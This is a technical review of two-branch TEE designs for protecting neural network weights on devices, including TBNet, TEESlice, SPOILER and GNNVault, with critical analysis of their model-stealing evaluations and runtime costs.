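TBNet needs a γ for every channel, which rules out using it unchanged on a network without batch normalisation. For convolutional networks, this is easy to fix. Ye and colleagues describe how to add batch normalisation to a trained layer without noticeably changing its output. The developer removes the layer's bias *b*, measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel over the training set, and sets γ = σ and β = *b* + μ. Then

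γ(x − μ)/σ + β = x − μ + *b* + μ = x + *b*,

which is what the layer produced before. These weights reflect the scale of the original layer, so the developer would still need to train with the penalty before using them to choose channels.

TBNet's pruning is harder to apply to transformers, the networks behind language models and many newer image classifiers. Transformers generally use layer normalisation, which also has a γ for each channel but, as *Amulet* explains, has to normalise each input afresh, even after training. It calculates the mean and variance across the channels, so removing one channel changes the values of all the others. Transformers also have skip connections around every block, so a channel usually has to be kept or removed throughout the network. A version of TBNet for transformers would need a different pruning rule, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested only convolutional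 networks on small images.

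## Can the protected part be planned before training?

TBNet's exposed branch starts with the private model's weights. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a method they call "partition before training". The developer first decides which part will run in the REE, fills it with public weights and freezes it. Training on private data then changes only the weights that will run in the TEE. The exposed weights can't reveal anything about the private data, because the data never influenced them.

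The simplest design of this kind, roughly that of eNNclave (2020), runs a public network in the REE and a single private layer in the TEE. When Zhang and colleagues tested eNNclave with only the last layer in the TEE, accuracy fell by 34% on average. A single layer at the end can only recombine the features the public network already extracts, and these may not suit the private task.

### Private slices on a public backbone

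TEESlice, Zhang and colleagues' own design, adds small private layers, called slices, at many points in the network. The exposed part is a public backbone, ResNet18 with its published weights. A slice takes the output of one backbone layer and adds its result to the input of a later layer. Each slice is one-eighteenth the size of the backbone layer it runs alongside.

Each slice has an importance score, α, which multiplies its output before it is added to the backbone layer's output. If a backbone layer outputs 4 and a slice with a score of 0.5 outputs 3, the next backbone layer receives 5.5. The slices therefore change the inputs to later backbone layers without ever changing the backbone's weights.

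The developer starts with slices between all pairs of backbone layers that are less than three layers apart. Training adjusts the slices and their scores together, using a loss that penalises complexity as well as errors. This part comes from NetTailor, an earlier method that was not meant for security and leaves too many slices for a TEE. TEESlice therefore prunes them:

1. Remove every slice with a score below 0.05.
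2. Measure the accuracy of the whole network.
3. If it is above 99% of the original model's accuracy, save this version and remove the slices with the lowest scores.
4. Retrain, whether or not step 3 removed anything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then ship the last saved version.

TBNet stops pruning at the first round that lowers accuracy too much. TEESlice keeps training after such a round and can resume pruning if accuracy recovers. Pruning can't weaken TEESlice's protection, because all the private weights are in the TEE however many slices remain. The developer only has to balance speed against accuracy and doesn't need to simulate a theft for each candidate, as TensorShield requires.

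For ResNet18, accuracy fell from 95.47% to 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.94% to 76.79% on CIFAR-100. The second result is below the 99% limit of 79.14%, though Zhang and colleagues may have applied the limit to a different set of images. Accuracy rose from 91.62% to 93.06% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and from 56.46% to 61.96% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, because every substitute uses ResNet18 as its backbone and ResNet18 is a better network than AlexNet.

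Excluding AlexNet, the models lost an average of 0.34% of their original accuracy. Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that TEESlice doesn't reduce accuracy. Their statistical test found no significant difference, but that doesn't show that there is none, and ResNet18 lost about three percentage points on CIFAR-100 despite the small average loss.

### Masking the features

Although the backbone's weights don't need to be hidden, its feature maps include the output of earlier slices, and an attacker who could read them might reconstruct those slices. As in ShadowNet, the TEE therefore adds a fresh random mask (a one-time pad) to everything it sends to the GPU and computes the backbone's non-linear steps itself.

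In the two-unit layer from the example of disguised weights, the units have weights (2, 1) and (1, 3), so they should output 10 and 15 for the input (3, 4). All arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, here 101, which means that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101.

1. The TEE adds the random mask (60, 99) to the input. This gives 63 and 103, and 103 becomes 2.
2. The GPU applies the public weights to (63, 2). This gives 128 and 69, and 128 becomes 27.
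3. The TEE has calculated beforehand that the mask alone produces 219 and 357, which become 17 and 54.
4. The TEE subtracts these from the GPU's results and gets the correct 10 and 15.

The prime *p* has to be larger than any output the layer can produce. With a prime of 7, the TEE would get 3 and 1 instead of the correct outputs. Zhang and colleagues round the features to 8 bits and state that *p* only has to exceed 2⁸, or 256, but this is enough only for the inputs. A convolution that adds up 576 products of 8-bit numbers can produce results in the millions.

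If the TEE used a mask twice, the attacker could subtract one masked input from the other and obtain the difference between the real inputs. Every image therefore needs new masks, which the developer or the idle TEE prepares in advance. The shortcut that Saini and colleagues broke would not be safe here.

### Checking the GPU's results

An attacker who controls the GPU could also return false results and watch how the label changes. TEESlice can detect the false results with Freivalds' algorithm, a 1977 method for checking a matrix multiplication without repeating it.

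In advance, the TEE picks a secret random vector *s* and calculates W*s*, where W is the layer's weight matrix. If *s* is (2, 5), then W*s* is (9, 17). Once the TEE has recovered the outputs 10 and 15, it compares two sums:

- outputs times *s*: 10×2 + 15×5 = 95
- inputs times W*s*: 3×9 + 4×17 = 95

If the GPU had made the second output one too high, the first sum would be 100 and the TEE would detect the error. An attacker who knew *s* could choose errors that cancel out, for instance by raising the first output by 5 and lowering the second by 2. Without knowing *s*, the attacker has about a one in *p* chance of passing the check with a wrong output, which is tiny for a large prime. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the check takes 1,536 multiplications, while recomputing the layer takes 589,824. Zhang and colleagues propose running the check periodically, so some tampering between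 checks could go undetected.

MirrorNet couldn't easily use this check on the exposed scores, because its TEE receives only a few channels of each feature map rather than a layer's full input.

### How well TEESlice protects and how fast it runs

Zhang and colleagues attacked TEESlice the same way as the earlier splits. They assumed the attacker knows the backbone and the slices' structure but not their weights. Over the 12 combinations of network and dataset, the surrogate was 1.23 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with at least 3.76 times for every earlier design. Li and colleagues report a ratio of 1.32 over their 20 combinations. Membership inference did no better than guessing in any of Zhang and colleagues' 12 combinations.

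The remaining excess over the baseline is probably not a leak. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 30.87% accuracy against TEESlice and 14.62% in the baseline, but the attacker started from a public ResNet18 against TEESlice and a public VGG16 in the baseline. When the attacker started from the public VGG16 against TEESlice as well, accuracy was 20.69%. Surrogates trained on a few hundred labels may easily vary by several points. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate did slightly worse than the baseline for all three networks. Giving the attacker up to 30,000 labels did not produce a significant difference from the baseline either.

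With TEESlice, the TEE performed an average of 4.95% of the computation over the 12 combinations and 3.44% over the 20. The earlier splits had to put 82% to 95% of the computation in the TEE to reduce model stealing to the black-box level. However, TEESlice's percentage seems to depend heavily on the size of the original model. On CIFAR-100 it was 5.33% for ResNet18 and 2.56% for ResNet34, though both substitutes used 56.92 MB of secure memory. Since the substitutes have the same backbone, they may well have had the same slices, so the percentage may be lower for ResNet34 only because the original model is larger.

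The percentage also seems to exclude the backbone's non-linear steps, which run in the TEE too. For VGG16 it was below 1%, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimate that such steps make up about 1.5% of a network's computation. The running times give a better idea of the burden. Zhang and colleagues measured them on a desktop computer with Intel's SGX and an Nvidia GTX 1080 GPU:

| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Images per second |
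|---|---|
| Wholly in the TEE | 7.67 |
| TEESlice | 63.81 |
| Unprotected, on the GPU | 288.56 |

TEESlice was about eight times faster than full protection and 4.5 times slower than no protection. Within the TEE, the slices took 40% of the running time and non-linear steps took 21%. Moving data took 36%, and the GPU accounted for under 3%, so a faster GPU would hardly help. When Li and colleagues ran the backbone on the ordinary CPU, TEESlice still processed 48.70 images per second, compared with 79.54 for the unprotected network on the same CPU.

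The gain is much larger for VGG16, which went from 1.55 to 72.80 images per second on CIFAR-10. This is partly because its substitute is built on ResNet18, which was almost three times as fast as VGG16 on this machine even without protection.

These speeds don't apply to a phone or small board. TEESlice exchanges data with the GPU at almost every layer. Its slices also used 32 to 64 MB of secure memory, while TrustZone's secure world typically gets 10 to 32 MB. The speeds also appear to exclude the time spent preparing masks, which Zhang and colleagues treat as offline work.

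### Adapters for transformers

In transformers, adapters can serve as the slices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune large models, freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices beside it. A rank-4 LoRA adapter for a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 6,144 weights, compared with 589,824 in the layer itself. A developer who fine-tunes a public model this way has already separated the private weights from the public ones.

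Li and colleagues extended TEESlice to such models. They found importance scores hard to train in transformers, so they ranked the adapters by the sum of the absolute values of their weights and pruned the lowest-ranked ones. In tests with four versions of the image classifier ViT on three datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 0.235%, and the remaining adapters accounted for 0.089% of the computation.

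That percentage doesn't include attention, the step in which a transformer compares parts of its input with one another. Attention multiplies two feature matrices, *x* and *y*, that both depend on the input. If the TEE masks them with *r* and *t*, the GPU computes

(*x* + *r*)(*y* + *t*) = *xy* + *xt* + *ry* + *rt*.

The TEE needs *xy*. It can compute *rt* in advance, but not *xt* or *ry*. Computing either of those two takes as much work as computing *xy* directly, so using the GPU would save no work.

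Li and colleagues solve this by replacing some of the attention steps with a linear version, which multiplies the features by trained weights and therefore works with masks. Linear attention is less accurate, so during training each layer blends the two kinds, and the loss penalises the share of ordinary attention. Afterwards, the developer uses only the linear version wherever the share of ordinary attention is small. But the linear version has new weights, which must be exposed to the GPU. If the developer trains them on private data, as the procedure seems to imply, the exposed part is no longer purely public. Training them on public data first would avoid this.

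The constant exchange between the GPU and the adapters also takes time. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces it by keeping only the most sensitive adapters in the TEE, in pruned form, and running the others on the GPU. It adds random noise during training and uses reinforcement learning to rank the adapters by how much they affect model stealing.

A surrogate reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the TEE held everything. Inference was two to three times faster than with earlier designs and used a quarter of the secure memory. However, the exposed adapters were trained on private data, so AegisGuard does not strictly follow the principle. Like TensorShield, it relies on measuring which private weights are useful to an attacker.

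Protecting adapters also makes sense only if they are what the developer wants to protect. *CoreGuard* (2024), a paper on protecting the general abilities of language models, objects that this approach mainly suits models built for a specific task. A company that trained its own language model from scratch would want to protect the backbone, which TEESlice would leave unprotected.

### A backbone for private graphs

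Sometimes no suitable public backbone exists. A graph network for a recommender system, for example, depends on the shop's own graph of linked products. The products' features, such as price and category, are public, but the links come from customer behaviour and are valuable. Each layer updates a product's features by mixing in those of linked products, so an ordinary deployment exposes the links as well as the weights.

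Ding and colleagues designed GNNVault for this case. The developer builds a substitute graph by linking each item to the two others with the most similar public features, and trains the backbone on it. The developer then freezes the backbone and trains a much smaller network, the rectifier, on the real links. The rectifier runs in the TEE, which also holds the real graph. GNNVault uses one-way transfer, so it needs no masks.

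On Cora, a standard graph of research papers, the original network was 80.4% accurate. The backbone alone reached 60.2%, and adding the rectifier raised this to 78.8%. The rectifier had about 22,000 weights and the backbone 188,000. A smaller rectifier with 8,800 weights, which used only the backbone's final output, was nearly as accurate at 78.2%.

GNNVault also hid the links well. Ding and colleagues scored attacks that tried to guess them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one test on Cora, the attack scored 0.972 on the unprotected network, 0.765 on GNNVault and 0.754 using the public features alone. The evidence that GNNVault protects the model's general ability is weaker because, like MirrorNet's, it comes from the accuracy gap. On the Pubmed graph, the backbone alone reached 66.6% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for the original.

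Making the backbone worse would not have been a good solution. When Ding and colleagues linked the items in Cora at random, the backbone's accuracy fell to 17.2%, but the complete model's accuracy was only 51.5%. A frozen backbone has to extract features that are useful to the secure part, and a thief can use those features too.

### SPOILER searches for the secure branch first

*SPOILER* (Kang, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the exposed branch useless to a thief but still useful to the TEE. It also criticizes TEESlice and TBNet for building the secure part around the backbone's structure. That structure suits a GPU, but the TEE's slower processor might need a quite different one.

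SPOILER therefore begins by searching for the secure branch's architecture. The exposed branch is a public network, such as ResNet-18 or ViT-Base. The secure branch can have a small block or none at each of several points along this network. Each block mixes information across either image positions or channels, and the search also chooses its size. The REE shrinks each feature map before sending it, using simple interpolation with no trained weights.

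The search has two goals:

maximise f(a, W\*(a)) and −g(a), subject to H(a) ≤ H_limit.

- a is a candidate architecture for the secure branch.
- W\*(a) is the set of weights that training gives it.
- f is the accuracy of the complete model on validation images, which the developer keeps out of training.
- g is the time for one inference with both branches running in parallel. Maximising −g means minimising this time.
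- H is the hardware the candidate needs, such as secure memory, and H_limit is the amount available. Kang and colleagues set the limit at 24 MB.

The two goals conflict, so there is usually no single best candidate. The search keeps those for which no other candidate is better on one goal without being worse on the other, and gives each a score:

S(a) = α f̃(a) + (1 − α)(1 − g̃(a)).

Here f̃ and g̃ are accuracy and time rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α sets the weight given to accuracy (it is unrelated to TEESlice's importance scores). Suppose three candidates are 90%, 92% and 93% accurate and take 10, 12 and 20 milliseconds. With α at 0.5, as in the main experiments, they score 0.50, 0.73 and 0.50. The developer would choose the second, which is one percentage point less accurate than the third but eight milliseconds faster.

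For a ViT with 13 blocks, there are more than 10²⁰ possible architectures, which SPOILER searches using Bayesian optimisation. It tests a few candidates and fits a statistical model to the results. The model predicts how well untested candidates would perform and how uncertain each prediction is, and SPOILER uses this to choose the next batch. The model assumes that only a few design choices matter much, which makes the large search space manageable.

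To save time, SPOILER trains each candidate for at most one pass through the data, with the backbone frozen. It therefore ranks candidates by how well they work after brief training with an intact backbone, although the final model's backbone will be damaged. Kang and colleagues report that the accuracy gains from the search carried over to the finished models.

### Training the exposed branch to fail

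After the search, SPOILER trains both branches together. Kang and colleagues call this step self-poisoning, and its loss is

L = β CE(M_c(x), y) + (1 − β) KD(M_c(x), M_t(x)) − λ CE(M_b(x), y).

- x is a training image and y its correct label.
- M_c gives the class scores of the complete model, M_b those of the exposed backbone alone, and M_t those of a teacher, another network that the complete model learns to imitate.
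- CE is cross-entropy, the measure of error in MirrorNet and TBNet.
- KD is a distillation loss, which is low when the complete model's scores resemble the teacher's.
- β balances the correct labels against the teacher, and λ sets the strength of the poisoning.

MirrorNet and TBNet lack the last term. Because this term is subtracted, training lowers the loss by making the backbone's own predictions worse. The secure branch reads the backbone's intermediate feature maps, which can remain useful even if the backbone's final scores are wrong.

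The poisoning term is unbounded, so training could always gain by making the backbone more wrong. Cross-entropy is 4.6 when the backbone gives the correct class a probability of 1%, and 13.8 when that probability is one in a million. Kang and colleagues therefore keep λ between 0.001 and 0.01 and limit the size of each update.

The backbone's wrong answers can still reveal the correct class, because the backbone has to recognise that class to give it a low score reliably. If its scores for three classes are 2, −9 and 1, a thief could guess that the second is correct. A loss that trained the backbone to give every class the same probability would avoid this weakness. In Kang and colleagues' stealing tests, surrogates built on the poisoned backbone did much worse than the black-box baseline, but those tests retrained the backbone and did not try taking its lowest-scoring class as the answer.

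The complete models stayed accurate. The table compares them with unprotected models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network | Dataset | Unprotected | SPOILER | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.70% | 93.34% | −0.36 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 74.32% | 72.05% | −2.27 |
| VGG16 | Tiny ImageNet | 62.14% | 66.26% | +4.12 |
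| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.44% | 95.84% | +0.40 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 79.55% | 80.68% | +1.13 |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 61.28% | 68.68% | +7.40 |
| ViT-Base | CIFAR-10 | 98.63% | 98.74% | +0.11 |
| ViT-Base | CIFAR-100 | 92.55% | 90.26% | −2.29 |
| ViT-Base | Tiny ImageNet | 90.88% | 90.65% | −0.23 |

The large gains on Tiny ImageNet probably come partly from the teacher, since distillation often improves a network by itself. An unprotected model trained with the same teacher would be a fairer comparison. Even so, the losses are small, and poisoning the exposed branch evidently doesn't have to ruin the whole model. In GNNVault, the random graph nearly did. SPOILER probably avoids this because it adjusts both branches together, whereas GNNVault's rectifier works with a backbone that is already fixed.

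### Frozen or poisoned?

TEESlice and SPOILER both start from a public network, but TEESlice leaves the public weights unchanged, while SPOILER retrains them on private data. With SPOILER, the developer can choose the secure branch's architecture in advance, but some of the privately trained weights remain outside the TEE. A developer using TEESlice can confirm that the exposed weights hold nothing private by comparing them with the published file. A developer using SPOILER has to attack each finished model to measure how much its backbone reveals, and may need to adjust λ and train again.

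In return, SPOILER can use one-way transfer without masks, whereas TEESlice's feature maps must cross in both directions. This is a strong argument for SPOILER's arrangement on phones and small boards, where world switches are slow and secure memory is limited.

TEESlice also depends more on the quality of the public backbone. Because the backbone stays frozen, the slices must compensate for any mismatch with the private task, and a larger mismatch would probably require more slices. ResNet18 worked well on the faces in UTKFace, but most of the test images showed everyday objects and animals like those in public training sets. A developer working with medical scans or factory sensors might find that the slices no longer fit in the TEE. SPOILER can adapt its backbone to such data, though Kang and colleagues tested it only on ordinary photographs.

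## How well do two-branch substitutes resist model stealing?

A thief with the device can copy the exposed branch and use it unchanged, or fine-tune it on some labelled images. The thief can also ignore the exposed branch and train a public network on labels from the device. This last attack works against every design that returns labels, even one that keeps the whole model in the TEE, and the black-box baseline measures how well it works. A two-branch substitute protects the model only if its exposed branch helps the thief no more than a public network would.

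### Copying the exposed branch

Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran the exposed branch of each TBNet model by itself and compared it with the complete substitute.

| Network | Dataset | Original model | Complete TBNet | Exposed branch alone | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG18 | CIFAR-10 | 91.29% | 90.72% | 69.80% | 20.92 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 92.27% | 91.68% | 10.00% | 81.68 |
| VGG18 | CIFAR-100 | 67.41% | 68.37% | 42.64% | 25.73 |
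| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 71.03% | 69.49% | 20.29% | 49.20 |

(The paper gives the last gap as 48.54, which does not match its own accuracies.)

The gaps for VGG18 are much wider than MirrorNet's 8.6-point gap for VGG-16. But the thief still gets a classifier that is about 70% accurate on CIFAR-10, without querying the device or training anything. On CIFAR-100, the copied branch is 42.64% accurate, compared with 1% for random guessing.

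The exposed branch of ResNet-20 scores exactly 10.00% on CIFAR-10, which matches random guessing but may overstate how well the network is protected. The test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes, so a network that gives every image the same label also scores exactly 10.00%. If that happened here, the branch's output is broken, but its earlier layers may still extract useful features. Leaving out the skip connections does not always destroy the output, since the same network reached 20 times the guessing rate on CIFAR-100.

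A thief might be able to repair a broken output by retraining only the final layer, which in a standard ResNet-20 for ten classes has just 650 parameters (64 × 10 weights and ten biases). Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested fine-tuning only on VGG18, so nobody knows how far fine-tuning would shrink the 81.68-point gap.

### Fine-tuning with all the training data

In the fine-tuning test, Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the original training data. With all of it, the exposed VGG18 branch reached 65.59% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 68.37% for the complete TBNet model. They take this gap as evidence that TBNet resists stealing even by an attacker who has the entire training set.

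Fine-tuning cut the gap from 25.73 points to 2.78, a reduction of 89%. The copy also ended up less than two points below the model that TBNet was meant to protect, which would be good enough for most of a thief's purposes.

However, the test is weak evidence for or against resistance to theft, because someone with all the training data has no need to steal the model. Kang and colleagues, who designed SPOILER, fine-tuned a public VGG16-BN on the whole of CIFAR-100 and reached 74.32% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reached 73.03% in the same way. Both results are well above the fine-tuned exposed branch and also above TBNet itself, so a thief with this much data would get a more accurate model by fine-tuning a public one than by using the exposed branch.

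Liu, Zhou and colleagues say the gap arises because pruning has made the exposed branch's architecture weaker than the original and because the secure branch adds accuracy. Both would be true even if the exposed weights held everything the original model had learned, so this explanation also has little to do with hidden weights.

A more useful measure would be the advantage that the exposed branch gives a thief who has *n* labelled images:

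advantage(*n*) = accuracy starting from the exposed branch − accuracy starting from the best public network.

With all 50,000 images of CIFAR-100 labeled, the exposed branch's advantage over a public network is roughly 65.59 − 74.32, or about −9 points. With no labels, it is about +42 points, because a public network with a new, untrained final layer can only guess. The advantage disappears somewhere in between. If it disappears at a few hundred images, the leak helps only attackers with very little labeled data, but if it lasts until 20,000, the leak helps almost all of them.

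Measuring how much the exposed branch helps an attacker would require training a public network on the same shares of data and plotting its results beside the branch's. Repeating the test with the same pruned architecture and random initial weights would separate the effect of the weights from that of the architecture. Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe neither control.

Liu and colleagues published no fine-tuning results for MirrorNet's exposed branch. In their survey, Li and colleagues class MirrorNet with DarkneTZ as a design that protects the last layers, but they attacked only DarkneTZ. Their DarkneTZ results do not apply to MirrorNet, because MirrorNet's exposed branch has different weights from the original model and its secure branch runs alongside nearly every layer.

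### A re-test with few labels

Kang and colleagues published the only comparison of TBNet with later designs. They rebuilt TBNet from its paper because the code is not public. They used the same kind of attack as Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, with the number of queries set to 1% of the training set size (500 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The table gives the accuracy of the resulting surrogates, so lower numbers suggest better protection.

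| Network | Dataset | No protection | Black-box baseline | TEESlice | TBNet | SPOILER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16-BN | CIFAR-10 | 93.70% | 67.37% | 67.76% | 31.66% | 14.21% |
| VGG16-BN | CIFAR-100 | 74.32% | 21.99% | 21.74% | 6.82% | 3.12% |
| VGG16-BN | Tiny ImageNet | 62.14% | 25.52% | 25.14% | 3.73% | 0.71% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.44% | 57.56% | 57.92% | 40.18% | 12.36% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 79.55% | 21.33% | 21.01% | 6.41% | 2.20% |
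| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 61.28% | 14.42% | 15.51% | 2.01% | 1.55% |

TEESlice matches the baseline to within about one point in every row, as expected if its exposed weights are purely public. TBNet and SPOILER are far below the baseline. Kang and colleagues conclude that SPOILER offers the strongest protection of the designs they tested.

The TBNet column is hard to reconcile with TBNet's own results. On CIFAR-100, the exposed VGG18 branch was 42.64% accurate before any attack, yet Kang and colleagues' surrogate, which also had 500 labels to learn from, reached only 6.82%. The networks are not identical, but access to labels should not leave an attacker with a model 36 points less accurate. Either the rebuilt exposed branch was much weaker than the original, or training on so few labels damaged weights that would have worked better unchanged. Kang and colleagues do not report the rebuilt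 branch's accuracy on its own, which would have shown which explanation is correct.

They may also have built something different from the original TBNet. They group it with TEESlice as a design that separates the private part before training, but TBNet's exposed branch starts with the private model's weights.

If TBNet's own figures are right, its exposed VGG18 branch gives an attacker a more accurate model than the baseline does. The branch scores 42.64% on CIFAR-100 with no queries, about 20 points more than a public VGG16-BN achieves with 500 queries. On CIFAR-10 it scores 69.80%, slightly more than the public network's 67.37%. MirrorNet's exposed VGG-16 exceeds the baseline by more, at 86.1%. These figures come from separate experiments, so the exact differences mean little, but the choice of VGG network alone is unlikely to explain a 20-point difference.

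The baseline also varies widely between experiments. For VGG16-BN on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured a baseline of 14.62%, while Kang and colleagues measured 67.37%. Both based the attack on Knockoff Nets and allowed about 500 queries, and their unprotected models were almost equally accurate, so the difference must come from how they trained the surrogate or which public weights they started from. A surrogate's accuracy is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline from the same experiment, and the higher baseline is probably the better guide to what a competent attacker can do.

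### Why a score below the baseline is not extra protection

SPOILER's 14.21% looks like a great improvement on a baseline of 67.37%. It would be one if the thief had to start from the exposed weights. But the thief can discard them and start from the public network, which gives 67.37% whatever is in the REE. The accuracy that matters is the better of the two:

thief's accuracy = max(best result using the exposed weights, best result without them).

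For VGG16-BN on CIFAR-10, this gives 67.37% for SPOILER, 67.37% for TBNet as Kang and colleagues rebuilt it, and 67.76% for TEESlice. The three designs resist this attack about equally well.

A thief who trains both surrogates could easily find the better one by holding back 20 of the 500 labelled images to test them. The surrogate from the poisoned branch should get about three right and the one from the public network about 13, so poisoning would hurt only a thief who didn't check the result.

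This is why Zhang and colleagues call the black-box setting the "upper bound" of the protection that a split can offer.

In the SPOILER paper, Kang and colleagues replaced a growing share of a public network's weights with weights from a normally trained private model, weights from a model trained to be wrong, or random numbers. The normally trained weights raised the surrogate's accuracy, while the other two lowered it below what the public network achieved alone. Random numbers lowered it because they are a worse starting point for training. They cannot protect the private model better than hiding it completely, since neither reveals anything about its weights.

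A low score also does not prove that the exposed weights are as uninformative as random ones. ShadowNet's disguised weights scored far below the baseline too, until the ArrowMatch attack matched them to public weights. SPOILER's weights are not disguised in this way, but they have been through private training, so a thief who understands the method might extract more from them than Kang and colleagues did.

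Kang and colleagues recommend setting SPOILER's λ, the strength of the poisoning, so that the surrogate scores below the baseline and the complete model loses no more than three points of accuracy. Against the attack they tested, reaching the baseline would be enough, and a smaller λ might then preserve more accuracy. A developer might still want some margin in case of better attacks, but nobody has shown that a lower score under this attack predicts a lower score under another.

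TBNet's results raise a similar question about the exposed branch as a whole. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues removed it and retrained the secure branch alone on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.57% for VGG18 and 89.41% for ResNet-20, compared with 90.72% and 91.68% for the complete substitutes. (The paper reports slightly larger drops because it measures them from the original models' accuracies.) The exposed branch therefore adds two to three percentage points, which they present as proof that it is necessary. But a developer could give up those points and ship the secure branch alone, which would expose no weights and so reach the black-box baseline by definition.

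### How high the baseline can go

A defence can match the baseline of hiding the whole model and still offer little protection. When Kang and colleagues hid an entire ViT-Base model that was 98.63% accurate on CIFAR-10, the attacker still built a surrogate with 93.27% accuracy from a public ViT and 500 labels, because the public network was already good at recognising everyday objects. Hiding the model gave much more protection on CIFAR-100, where the same attack reached only 32.03% accuracy, compared with 92.55% for the private model.

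The thief could also choose a public network of a different type. Kang and colleagues' VGG16-BN substitute is 93.34% accurate on CIFAR-10, and a thief could train a public ViT on the labels it predicts. About one label in 15 would be wrong, but the ViT would probably come close to the substitute's accuracy. The 67.37% baseline for VGG16-BN would then be more than 20 points too low for every design in the table.

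Li and colleagues attacked TEESlice substitutes for ResNet34 and found some evidence that the choice of surrogate matters. A surrogate that copied the substitute's own structure scored 34.19% on STL-10 and 10.67% on CIFAR-100, while one that started from a public ResNet34 scored 42.02% and 20.54%. The benefit was not consistent for other networks, but the ResNet34 result suggests that hiding an architecture does little to stop someone who only wants a working classifier, since a different architecture may serve the thief better. Hiding the architecture is still worthwhile if it is valuable in itself.

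A developer who wants to make stealing harder than the baseline would have to limit what a thief can learn from the labels. Sun, Jiang and colleagues mention Beowulf, a training method that gives a model narrower and more complicated boundaries between classes, so that a thief needs more labels to trace them. A developer could combine such a method with a two-branch substitute, but it would work just as well for a model entirely in the TEE.

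### Attacks that remain untested

The most important missing test concerns the feature maps that the exposed branch sends to the TEE. A thief can compute them for any image and could use them to build a replacement for the secure branch:

1. Run an image through the exposed branch and record the feature maps it sends.
2. Ask the device for the image's label.
3. Repeat for all the available images.
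4. Train a small network to predict the labels from the recorded feature maps.

The exposed branch stays unchanged throughout. This matters for SPOILER because its poisoned backbone still produces feature maps useful enough for the secure branch to reach 93.34% accuracy. Kang and colleagues' surrogates instead retrain the backbone, which may destroy the features the thief needs. A thief with 500 labels would train a secure branch less well than the owner did with 50,000. But the feature maps have already adapted to the private task, so the thief might still beat the public network. If so, the exposed branch would leak information that the current tests miss.

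A thief who knew about the poisoning could also try to undo it, for instance by treating the backbone's lowest-scoring class as its answer or by changing how the surrogate trains. Researchers have found the same problem in language and image-generating models whose weights are meant to resist harmful fine-tuning. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, points out that an attacker who can alter the weights as well as the inputs has far more options, which makes such defences much harder to evaluate. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) describes how the resistance can fail when the attacker's settings, such as the learning rate, differ from those the defender assumed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) proves that an adaptive attacker can efficiently get around any defence that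 works by slowing fine-tuning. None of these papers tested SPOILER, but they give reason to distrust results from a single attack with fixed settings.

The limit on queries also needs testing. On a Raspberry Pi 3, TBNet's VGG18 takes about two seconds to classify an image, so a thief could collect 500 labels in 16 minutes and 50,000 in 27 hours. Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice with higher query limits, but Kang and colleagues report results for SPOILER only at the 1% limit. More queries would raise both the attack's accuracy and the baseline, so the gap between them could widen, narrow or change sign.

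None of these attackers tampers with the data in the shared buffers either. A thief who did could learn about the secure branch from the labels the TEE then returns, and combine that information with the exposed weights.

The published tests of MirrorNet, TBNet and SPOILER are also narrow because they report only accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a surrogate gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong, and how often an input crafted to fool the surrogate also fools the original. The last measure matters for face-recognition checks, where an attacker may want to get past the model rather than resell it.

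No outside group appears to have published an attack on any of the three designs, except Kang and colleagues, who re-tested TBNet using their own rebuilt version. The lack of published attacks is weak evidence of security, because several methods of disguising exposed weights also looked safe until other researchers attacked them. Designers of two-branch substitutes could make outside testing much easier by publishing the exposed branches of a few finished models, together with a service that returns labels. This would reveal nothing extra, since anyone who controls the device can already read those weights.

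## What do two-branch substitutes cost in time and memory on small hardware?

A two-branch substitute runs two networks for every input and calls the TEE at almost every layer. It can be faster than running the original model inside the TEE if the secure branch is much smaller, or if the two branches run at the same time. Researchers have timed MirrorNet, TBNet and SPOILER on real boards. The MirrorNet measurements are the most detailed and can be used to estimate roughly how long each layer takes.

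### The cost of one small layer

Liu and colleagues wanted developers to be able to compare possible secure branches without building each one. On a Raspberry Pi 3B, they sent buffers of different sizes to a trusted application that returned immediately. They then timed convolutions and dense layers of various sizes inside the TEE, and fitted a straight line to each set of results. In microseconds, the lines are:

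- call to the TEE = 345.9 + 4.888 × kilobytes sent
- convolution in the TEE = 504.3 + 0.03938 × multiply-adds
- dense layer in the TEE = 465.6 + 0.02666 × multiply-adds

A multiply-add is one multiplication and the addition that goes with it.

Suppose the REE sends the TEE one channel of 28 by 28 numbers, each 32 bits long. That is 3.136 kilobytes, so the call takes 345.9 + 15.3, or about 361 microseconds. The TEE applies one 5 by 5 kernel and gets a 24 by 24 output. This requires 25 × 576 = 14,400 multiply-adds, which take 504.3 + 567.1, or about 1,071 microseconds. The layer takes about 1.4 milliseconds in total. The two constants, 345.9 and 504.3 microseconds, make up 59% of that and would be the same for an even smaller layer.

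The balance changes quickly as the secure branch widens, because multiply-adds grow with the square of the number of channels. All times in the table are in microseconds.

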